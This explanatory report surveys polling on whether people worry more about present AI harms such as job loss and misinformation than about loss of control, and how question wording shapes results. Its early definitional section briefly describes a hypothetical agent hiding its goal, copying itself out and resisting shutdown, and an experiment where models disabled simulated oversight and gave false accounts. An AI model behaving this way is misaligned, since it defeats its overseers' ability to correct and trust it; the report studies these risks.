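# Why people worry more about present AI harms than about losing control of AI

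## What is being compared when people rank AI risks?

Researchers who study public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) examine which dangers from AI people worry about, how strongly, and why. They draw on opinion polling, the psychology of hazards and political science. Interest in the subject grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls, members of the public have usually said they worry more about job loss, misinformation, crime or harm to children than about AI systems escaping human control.

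Present AI harms and the risk of losing control of AI overlap, and "worry more" can mean several things that do not always go together. Both points need clarifying before anyone can explain why people worry more about present harms.

### Near-term harm, misuse and loss of control

A near-term harm is damage from AI that is already happening or that people expect soon. One example is a freelance writer losing commissions because clients have started using a chatbot. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, cites a study of one online labour platform. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs there had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Near-term harms also include biased automated decisions, fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people).

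Misuse is harm that people do deliberately, using AI that works as they intend. For example, a fraudster might clone a grandson's voice to talk a pensioner out of her savings.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, run its data centres. Training has left the agent with a goal its developers never intended. It hides this goal during testing, copies itself to outside servers, and keeps running after the company tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of scenario: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to do so, and people deploy it where it has enough access to do harm. They reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. An early chatbot that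 told a user it could blackmail and ruin them doesn't meet the definition, because although nobody intended that behaviour, its developers could still fix it or switch it off.

People could also lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to AI, without any system resisting them. The same authors call this passive loss of control. A respondent who tells a pollster that they fear "humans losing control to AI" could mean either kind.

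An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment. Loss of control could lead to either, and so could misuse, for instance if someone used AI to help build a biological weapon capable of ending civilisation. But an AI system could also slip out of control and do enormous damage without threatening humanity as a whole. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Poll answers about AI causing human extinction are therefore not interchangeable with answers about AI acting beyond human control.

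These categories can overlap, because "near-term" describes timing, "misuse" describes human intent, and "existential" describes how bad the outcome could be. AI-aided cyberattacks, for example, fit several of them. Criminal groups and state-backed hackers already use AI in their operations, and in November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Such attacks are therefore both a present harm and a case of misuse. The same skills could cause a catastrophe if used against power grids or financial systems. They also matter for loss of control, because an AI system that is good at hacking would be better able to resist people trying to stop it.

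Large-scale loss of control is a future scenario, but researchers have already seen small pieces of it in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A person could also deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

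In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) accept that existential and immediate risks need not exclude each other, although public debate often treats them as competing concerns. The contrast is still usable because losing a job to a chatbot and losing control of an AI agent are different enough that people can hold separate views on them. But the size of any difference will depend on which risks a pollster puts in each category, and moving cyberattacks from one to the other may change the result.

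### Likelihood, severity, concern, salience and the wish for action

A pollster who chose to compare job loss and loss of control would still have at least five things to find out about each.

The most obvious things being compared are judged likelihood (how probable people think the harm is) and judged severity (how bad they think it would be). A single question can easily mix these up. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They later realised that this question might be conflating likelihood with impact, so they split it into one about the chance of each outcome within ten years and another about how significant its impact would be if it happened. Someone who gives loss of control a one-in-fifty chance but thinks it would be the worst event in history can answer both new questions clearly, though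 it is hard to predict how they would answer the old one.

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about a risk. It is not simply the product of how likely and how severe they think the risk is. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, argued that judging the level of a risk is a fairly intellectual exercise, while worry is an emotional reaction. The two correlated only weakly in his data, even for the same hazard. A worry score is therefore poor evidence of how likely someone thinks a danger is, or of whether they have considered its likelihood at all.

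Salience is how readily people think of a risk unprompted and how high they rank it among other problems. Political scientists have often measured it with a question that the polling firm Gallup has used for decades, about the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that this question mixes two things. An issue can matter a great deal to someone without being a problem, because things are going well, and something can be a problem without mattering much. He wrote the combination as a product:

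important problem = b × |S − Q|

Here b is the weight a person gives the issue, with the weights on all issues adding up to 1. S is what the person wants, and Q is the policy or outcome they get. The most important problem is the issue with the largest product of b and the distance between S and Q. This simple version leaves out the exponent that Wlezien allows on the distance.

Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and AI a weight of 0.2. The economy is 2 units away from what she wants and AI is 4 units away, so multiplying weight by distance gives the economy a score of 1.0 and AI 0.8. If everything else scores lower, she names the economy as the most important problem. If the economy then improves until it is only 1 unit away, its score drops to 0.5 and she names AI instead, though neither AI nor her opinion of it has changed. The reverse happens in a recession. Salience, unlike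 concern, is relative, so AI can fall down the list even in a year when people have become more worried about it.

Changing the word "problem" to "issue" does not solve this. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings, found the answers "strikingly similar", and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive".

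The last of the five is the wish for government action, on which the evidence from older hazards conflicts. *Consequences of perceived risk* (Sjöberg, 1999) found that people rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as fatal ones, such as getting AIDS. That makes sense if they were thinking about probability, since colds are very common. But their demand for reducing a risk depended most on how severe they expected the consequences to be. If the same holds for AI, a person could give loss of control a low risk rating and still want strict rules against it.

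*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* suggests otherwise. In a survey of 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts, worry largely explained differences in how much people wanted action, and worry depended heavily on how probable they judged the risk to be. If the same holds for AI, low worry about loss of control would go with weak demand for rules. Neither result settles the matter for AI, so pollsters who want to know what people would like their government to do should ask them directly.

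### How the format of a question changes the answer

Pollsters can ask people to rate each risk on a scale, tick risks on a list, choose between two, rank several, or answer in their own words. These methods produce similar-looking percentages that mean different things.

When people rate AI risks, they score each one separately, so they can express one worry without giving up another. This makes ratings more useful for measuring concern than for measuring priorities. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison point out in an explainer for Good Authority (2024) that a respondent can call every issue very important even if this is not true. The pollster also has to decide which ratings count as "worried". Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave Americans a list of 20 possible harms from AI and had them flag the ones that concerned them personally,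 then rate their worry on a five-point scale. It counted anyone at 2 or above, meaning at least "somewhat worried", as worried, which is a generous threshold. Setting it at 4 would lower every figure, and could change the order of the harms if some frighten a few people badly and others make many people mildly uneasy.

Tick-lists are a problem partly because people can fill them in quickly. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) explain in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* that a blank box may mean that the item does not apply, that the person is undecided, or that they never read that far. They compared tick-lists with separate yes/no questions in 16 experiments on university students. Students endorsed 4.1 items on average with the tick-list and 5.0 with yes/no questions, and spent about two and a half times as long on the yes/no questions.

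Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* reports a larger experiment, with 4,581 American adults. Yes/no questions about bad experiences, such as losing a job, produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average than a tick-list did, but the ranking of the items hardly changed. Those questions asked about things that had or had not happened to people. The ranking did change in an earlier test on personal traits, where 78% of people said yes to the statement that honour and duty were their core values but only 44% ticked it on a list, and it fell from second place to fourth. Questions about worry over AI seem closer to those about traits than to those about experiences, so the question format may affect how AI risks rank.

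Survey researchers call the yes/no format "forced-choice" because each item needs an answer. The term is easily confused with a forced choice in the ordinary sense, where people must pick one of two risks. The ordinary kind shows which risk people put first, but not how much more it worries them or whether they worry much about either.

Ranking extends the same trade-off to a longer list. A pollster may ask people to order the whole list or pick only the top few, and each item added makes it harder for the others to reach the top places. In the same survey, Anthropic had people choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and warned that these percentages cannot be compared with the ones for fears. A hope counted only if a person chose it over 14 others, whereas a fear counted if the person was at least "somewhat worried" about it.

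Open questions, which people answer in their own words, come closest to measuring salience. The results can differ greatly from those of questions with a prepared list. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from just after the 2008 presidential election, when pollsters asked voters which single issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of five options, 58% chose it. Without a list, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that was not among the five. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested the open format experimentally and found that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns.

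Open answers also have drawbacks. According to *Question Wording*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, they are hard to sort into categories and hard to interpret when only a few people give any one response. Both problems apply to answers about AI. If someone writes "AI taking over", a coder has to decide whether that means taking over jobs or the world. Earlier questions can also affect answers. People who have just answered questions about the economy are more likely to name it as the top problem, so a poll that opens with ten questions about AI will probably make people more likely to name AI.

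### Ten people, several gaps

Imagine ten people who agree completely. Each rates their worry about job loss at 8 out of 10 and their worry about loss of control at 7. Each also worries about the cost of housing, at 9. The pollster can report the following, all of it accurate:

| What the pollster reports | Job loss | Loss of control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worry out of 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 point on the scale |
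| Share "concerned" (5 or more) | 100% | 100% | 0 percentage points |
| Share "very concerned" (8 or more) | 100% | 0% | 100 percentage points |
| Share choosing it as the bigger worry of the two | 100% | 0% | 100 percentage points |
| Share naming it, unprompted, as their top problem | 0% | 0% | 0 percentage points |

One headline could be that everyone fears losing control of AI, and another could be that nobody ranks it first. Every answer in the last row is housing, on the assumption that people name their biggest worry.

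Ten other people might rate job loss at 8 and loss of control at 2. If asked which of the two worries them more, they would all choose job loss. That produces the same 100-point gap as in the first group, even though these people are barely worried about loss of control. The groups differ when we compare the share of people who rate each risk at 5 or more, where the gap is zero in the first group and 100 points in the second.

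Polls can mislead about change over time in the same way. If the first ten people's worry about loss of control rises from 7 to 9, the share who are "concerned" stays at 100%, but all ten switch sides when they have to choose which of the two risks worries them more.

Real respondents disagree with one another, which makes these extremes less likely but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose six of the ten rate job loss at 8 and loss of control at 7, and the other four do the opposite. Job loss then averages 7.6 and loss of control 7.4, but job loss leads by 20 percentage points when respondents must choose between the two. A figure for the lead of near-term harms over loss of control is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows whether it measures concern, salience or a forced choice.

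## Which AI risks do people worry about most, and has the order changed?

In most surveys that let Americans compare AI risks, they rank near-term harms above loss of control. The gap is more than ten percentage points in the largest survey, but it disappears when pollsters ask what the government should treat as important, and it can reverse when the near-term harm is losing one's own job. General worry about AI eased after 2023 but had risen again on most measures by the spring of 2026. Changes in the order of the risks are harder to establish because the main trend series track concern about job loss and human extinction separately.

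### Long lists put near-term harms first

Anthropic's survey, which listed 20 possible harms, is by far the largest. The polling firm YouGov ran it between 1 November and 11 December 2025, questioning 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. Anthropic counted 64% as worried about job loss, 56% about cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves because they rely on AI) and 52% about misinformation. Job loss was the most common worry in every state, ranging from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa.

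About nine months before the public warnings of September 2026, fewer Americans worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Anthropic also reports that for all but three of the harms, most people were "not worried", and that every harm worried at least a quarter of them. The share worried about AI going rogue must therefore have been between 25% and 50%, which is 14 to 39 points lower than the share worried about job loss.

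A much smaller study found a similar order but a different top concern. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports how 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025 rated 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, on a five-point scale. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job loss in fourth place. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", which is close to passive loss of control, came seventh. Superintelligence, defined as AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully, came thirteenth.

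Only the top three risks ranked clearly above the rest. Below them, the margins of error of many neighbouring items overlap, so people may be about as worried about the thirteenth risk as the eighth. On average, people were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything on the list except the suffering of AI systems. People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Respondents therefore differed largely in how worried they were about AI overall, and less in how they ranked the risks.

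The widest gap comes from a 2026 YouGov survey about technology in general. It found that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, 43 points fewer than for misinformation. Respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons, though, so it's unclear how many had AI in mind.

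The near-term harm that ranks first varies from list to list. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey of 1,320 American adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. The figures were 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs and 51% for the accuracy of online news. The survey didn't ask about loss of control, so it can't be used to compare that worry with worry about present harms, but it shows that job loss ranks first on some lists partly because of which other harms are included.

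### What people choose when they can pick only one

Two pollsters have asked Americans whether they worry more about AI acting by itself or about another danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 12% gave no opinion.

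This 19-point lead is for misuse over loss of control, and it leaves open whether people worry more about present harms than future ones. Both options describe harm to humanity, so the scale of the damage is roughly the same and only who causes it differs. The 52% would include people who worry about a terrorist using AI to design a virus as well as people who think of voice-cloning fraud.

In July 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*. The paper reports whether voters worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. It describes them as leaning towards the economy, which suggests a modest lead. Job displacement was voters' second-biggest worry about AI, just behind whether they could trust and rely on the models they use.

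People who choose one danger as the greater worry can still be concerned about the other. In the same September survey, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33% had picked autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% were concerned about human survival without choosing that option.

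### How many people fear for human survival?

The events of the previous weeks may not explain the 73% figure, since pollsters had reported similar numbers years before. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov they believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, the radio station WIOD reported in *Poll* (2023). In Britain, YouGov likewise found that 75% of 1,287 adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were very concerned.

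All three questions ask what AI "could" do. The share is lower when the question asks about what AI "will" do. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share can fall further when pollsters ask how likely extinction is instead of how worried people are. Jain (2026) reports one such survey in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

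In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw a very small risk or none.

| Who asked, and when | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
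| YouGov, reported by WIOD, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Politico, reported by Landymore, September 2026 | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds say at least moderate |
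| YouGov, April 2023 | AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
| The Argument, reported by Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% say likely |

One person can give all of these answers without contradiction. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, found that the median American estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call it moderate, say that AI could threaten human survival, feel concerned about it, and deny that extinction is likely. Most of the spread in the table may therefore come from how the questions were worded, and comparing the 46% of April 2023 with the 73% of September 2026 would greatly exaggerate how much opinion had changed.

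### One's own job and everyone else's

Wording matters as much in questions about present harms. "Job loss" can mean mass unemployment or the respondent losing her own job, and people are much less worried about the second.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten of the 1,397 adults surveyed by telephone on 19–23 March expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Travis M. found the same pattern for AI in general, with 43% of his participants more concerned about its effects on society than on their own lives and only 2.4% more concerned about themselves.

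People can worry more about extinction than about near-term harm when the question is about their own job. In a YouGov survey of 1,110 American adults in November and December 2024, summarised by the marketing publication MarketingProfs, 36% were concerned that AI might end the human race. In the same survey, 72% were not concerned about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, so at most 28% were. Retired people have no job to lose, which lowers the 28%, but even among workers in the later Quinnipiac survey the figure was only 30%.

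At the other extreme, Futurism reports that 71% of the more than 4,400 adults in a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI would put large parts of the workforce permanently out of a job. Nearly as many, 67%, believed AI would have consequences beyond our control, although "consequences" is vague enough to include unemployment.

### Government priorities and the most important issues

The gap closes when people are asked what the government should do. In a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, as Fortune reported in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

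One of the people interviewed for the story, a truck driver from Minnesota, said his top concern was the possible loss of jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which machines kill people, and said people relate to it. A single-choice question would have recorded only his concern about jobs. But "human control" is a broad phrase. A person might rate it as extremely important because they want a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis, without ever having imagined an AI system that resists being switched off. The result is strong evidence that people want humans in charge, but weaker evidence about what they fear would happen otherwise.

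AI as a whole still ranks low among political issues. In the survey that Jain reports, only 6% of voters placed it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought extinction was likely and also ranked AI as a top issue.

About a third of the voters who gave AI priority (2% out of 6%) thought it likely to wipe out humanity, compared with a little over a quarter of everyone else. These proportions are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that believing extinction is likely has little to do with whether a voter gives AI priority. Jain and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly.

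### Evidence from Britain

In May 2026, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* reported that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. Six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest. The share worried about economic effects is close to the 75% who told YouGov they were concerned about an eventual threat to humanity. As in America, people report high levels of concern about both risks when they rate each one separately.

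When people describe their concerns in their own words, they tend to mention present dangers. YouGov had an AI interviewer ask UK residents open-ended questions, then sorted their answers into topics. Of those interviewed, 32% mentioned misuse and online harms, such as scams, fraud and deepfakes, and 26% mentioned ethics, fairness and social impact. In October 2026, after a month of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust. About half of Britons were using AI every week.

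### Has worry grown since 2023?

Two surveys from the spring of 2026 show how easily a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in opinion. Between 19 and 23 March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adults a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied. 47% ticked "concerned", fewer than the 54% who ticked "cautious". Concern almost certainly didn't nearly halve in a week, but people often compare differently worded surveys taken a year apart and conclude that opinion has changed.

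Pollsters can avoid the problem by repeating a question in the same words. Long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare, however, because most surveys capture only a single moment, according to the research site Our World in Data. YouGov has asked its question about the end of the human race several times. In a later round, in November 2023, 18% of 1,989 adults were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The polling firm Echelon Insights asked voters identical questions in July 2023 and August 2025, and *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, by James and Elbaum, summarises the results. Quinnipiac and the Annenberg center have also repeated some of their questions.

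| What people said | Source | Results in order of date |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, via YouGov, YouGov and MarketingProfs | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (November–December 2024) |
| AI makes them feel worried | James and Elbaum | 49% (July 2023), 40% (August 2025) |
| AI makes them feel scared | James and Elbaum | 29% (July 2023), 22% (August 2025) |
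| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll and Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | Quinnipiac University Poll | 21% (April 2025), 30% (March 2026) |
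| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

Concern about extinction fell by ten points in the year and a half after April 2023, and general worry about AI fell by nine between the summers of 2023 and 2025. But the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, more than sampling error would normally produce. Gallup (2026), which runs an annual survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes.

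Not all the evidence shows a rebound. The Foundation for American Innovation found that around four in ten voters felt worried in July 2026, a lower share than three years before. Perhaps people can expect worse results from AI without feeling more anxious about it day to day. Annenberg's researchers also found no significant change in expectations for the country during the first half of 2026, either in the totals or in the individual answers of the 1,241 people who took part in both waves.

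Those same people became much more hostile to data centres, a local and visible form of AI. Opposition to building new ones in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while overall expectations of AI stayed the same.

Concern about AI causing human extinction has grown among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%, a gap of 17 points.

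None of this shows whether the gap between worry about near-term harms and worry about longer-term risks has widened or narrowed. Both the expectation of fewer jobs and liberals' concern about extinction have risen considerably, but the increases aren't directly comparable because the first is in a forecast, the second is in a worry, and their starting dates are two years apart. A proper test would require asking about both risks in the same survey, more than once and with the same wording. The data also don't show whether reports in 2025 linking teenage suicides to chatbots made people more worried about children. The Annenberg center, for example, asked about children's online safety in its summer 2026 wave but not in the spring one.

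### Did public warnings change people's minds?

The statement on extinction risk that scientists and company heads signed in May 2023 is the clearest early case, because pollsters had asked relevant questions beforehand. YouGov had been asking people in Britain to choose up to three threats as the most likely causes of human extinction. Shortly after the statement, it found that the share choosing AI had risen by ten points. Rethink Priorities puts the new share at about 17%, still far behind nuclear war at 55% and climate change at 38%. Support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI had risen by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

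However, Britons were no more likely than a year earlier to believe that an extinction event would happen in their lifetime. The statement seems to have changed which dangers people thought of, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was overall. ChatGPT also spread widely during that year, so the change can't all be attributed to the statement. In the United States, YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race slipped from 46% in April 2023, before the statement, to 43% in November. If the statement raised American concern, the increase had disappeared within six months.

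A second wave of warnings came in the autumn of 2026. In September a researcher left Anthropic, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Landymore notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call. Quinnipiac's survey at the end of the month came after these events and after warnings about AI agents going rogue.

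Polls from those weeks found high concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Politico poll, published two days earlier, found that two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate chance of destruction. Its results came out so soon after Amodei's appeal that some respondents may have answered before hearing about it, and there was no earlier round of the same question to compare with. These polls show what people believed in September 2026, but they can't show on their own that the warnings caused those beliefs.

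YouGov's reporting points to rising concern about AI in both the US and Britain. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a survey of 18–21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain after that week's warnings.

Other measures hardly moved. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life in March, and 53% did in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February, and the AP-NORC figure in October was 64%. The comparison between these two polls is rough because their questions were worded differently, and 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave a definite answer. Results from similar questions can also differ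 by several points within weeks. YouGov (2026) found 71% of Americans saying AI was moving too fast in early May, but at the end of the month, with slightly different wording, only Democrats reached 71%.

The warnings most plausibly raised concern about AI's most extreme dangers without much changing how people expected AI to affect their own lives. That would narrow the gap in concern. But this is an inference from separate surveys, and respondents who had to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents in late September still chose misuse far more often.

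Even support for a halt varied with the options people were given. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac gave people four choices, and 30% chose stopping powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. The middle option probably explains more of that difference than the two weeks between the polls.

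### Does everyone have the same gap?

Women worry somewhat more than men. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. Travis M. also found women slightly more concerned overall, with the clearest differences on autonomous weapons and inequality. Because those two risks are so different, sex seems to affect the general level of worry more than the order of the risks. Income made little difference in the March survey for households earning up to $200,000 a year, with about four in ten people very concerned in every group, but the share was 31% above that level.

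Young adults are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of people under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac found that the share of people expecting fewer job opportunities ranged from 81% in Generation Z, born from 1997 onwards, to 57% in the generation born before 1946. These job worries make near-term harm a bigger concern among young people, but they may also worry more about losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern about the pace of AI development than people over 60 did.

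Findings on party differences are similarly mixed. Anthropic found that job loss worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, a much smaller difference than the current one between liberals and conservatives on extinction. If both findings hold generally, the gap between worry about job loss and worry about extinction is wider on the right. But the Annenberg figures for a negative effect on jobs were 66% and 50%, a difference almost as large as the one on extinction. Politico found a smaller divide on extinction, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump seeing at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

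People's worries vary with their experience of AI. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used it daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. People who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list. But in the 2024 YouGov survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% overall. Familiarity with AI might therefore narrow the gap between the two worries, by making people less afraid of job loss and more afraid of extinction.

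Using AI is different from knowing about it, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults, concluded that use seems to increase people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Travis M. found no relationship between self-reported knowledge and overall concern. When the Annenberg center asked about AI's effect on jobs in general, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected it to be negative. Regular users may feel safer about their own prospects while expecting as much damage to other people's as non-users do.

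## What makes a hazard feel dangerous?

Psychologists were studying why some hazards worry people more than others decades before pollsters began asking about AI. In their best-known approach, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers map the hazards by those ratings. This approach offers an explanation of why a technology that has killed few people can seem more dangerous than one that kills thousands every year. It is relevant to loss of control of AI because large-scale loss of control has not killed anyone yet.

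The approach grew out of a dispute over the question "How safe is safe enough?" In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to answer it from industry data, assuming that society had already found roughly the right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* reports his conclusion that the risk people accept from an activity rises with the cube of its benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as useful. Starr also concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

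But people may not want the risks they live with, so in 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked them directly. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. In half of all the judgments, people said the item should be safer, which counts against Starr's assumption.

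### From ratings to a map

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They kept the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. They also published the average rating of every item, so the method is easy to follow using their figures.

Some of the 75 participants judged each item's overall risk, meaning the risk of dying. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed 20 times as risky got 200. All 75 also rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The table gives the average ratings for two of the items and the factor (explained below) that each scale belonged to in 2013.

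| What the scale measures | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people take on the risk by choice | Voluntary | Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | Both |
| How soon death or injury follows | Immediate | Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | Unknown |
| Whether the people exposed know the risk | Known precisely | Not known | 3.59 | 2.14 | Unknown |
| Whether science knows the risk | Known precisely | Not known | 2.47 | 2.15 | Unknown |
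| Whether skill or care can prevent harm | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | Dread |
| How new the risk is | New | Old | 3.73 | 5.70 | Unknown |
| How many people it kills at once | One at a time | Large numbers | 5.97 | 4.10 | Dread |
| Whether people can think about it calmly | Calmly | With great dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | Dread |
| Whether a mishap would be fatal | Certainly not | Certainly | 5.71 | 4.68 | Dread and, in reverse, unknown |

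Researchers average the participants' ratings to give each hazard a score on each of nine scales. They then check which scales rise and fall together across the hazards. In 2013, the risks that people thought science did not understand tended to be the ones they thought the people exposed did not understand either, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hazards that people dreaded also tended to seem likely to kill, with a correlation of 0.75.

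When scales overlap this much, a few underlying dimensions, called factors, can replace them. Factor analysis finds these factors and gives each scale a loading on each one, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scale follows that factor. Two factors captured 84% of the variation in the 2013 averages and about 80% in 1978.

One factor is now usually called dread risk, and it marks a hazard as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and frightening. The other, unknown risk, marks a hazard as new, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic's review in the journal Science, *Perception of risk* (1987), helped to establish these names. Later studies by the same group added an unfair division of risks and benefits to dread risk, and effects that people cannot observe to unknown risk. Several studies have also found a third factor, the number of people exposed, as Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues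 (2018) note in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*

The last step is to plot the hazards, using each one's score on the two factors as its coordinates. A standard formula for the score is:

score = (L₁z₁ + L₂z₂ + … + L₉z₉) / λ

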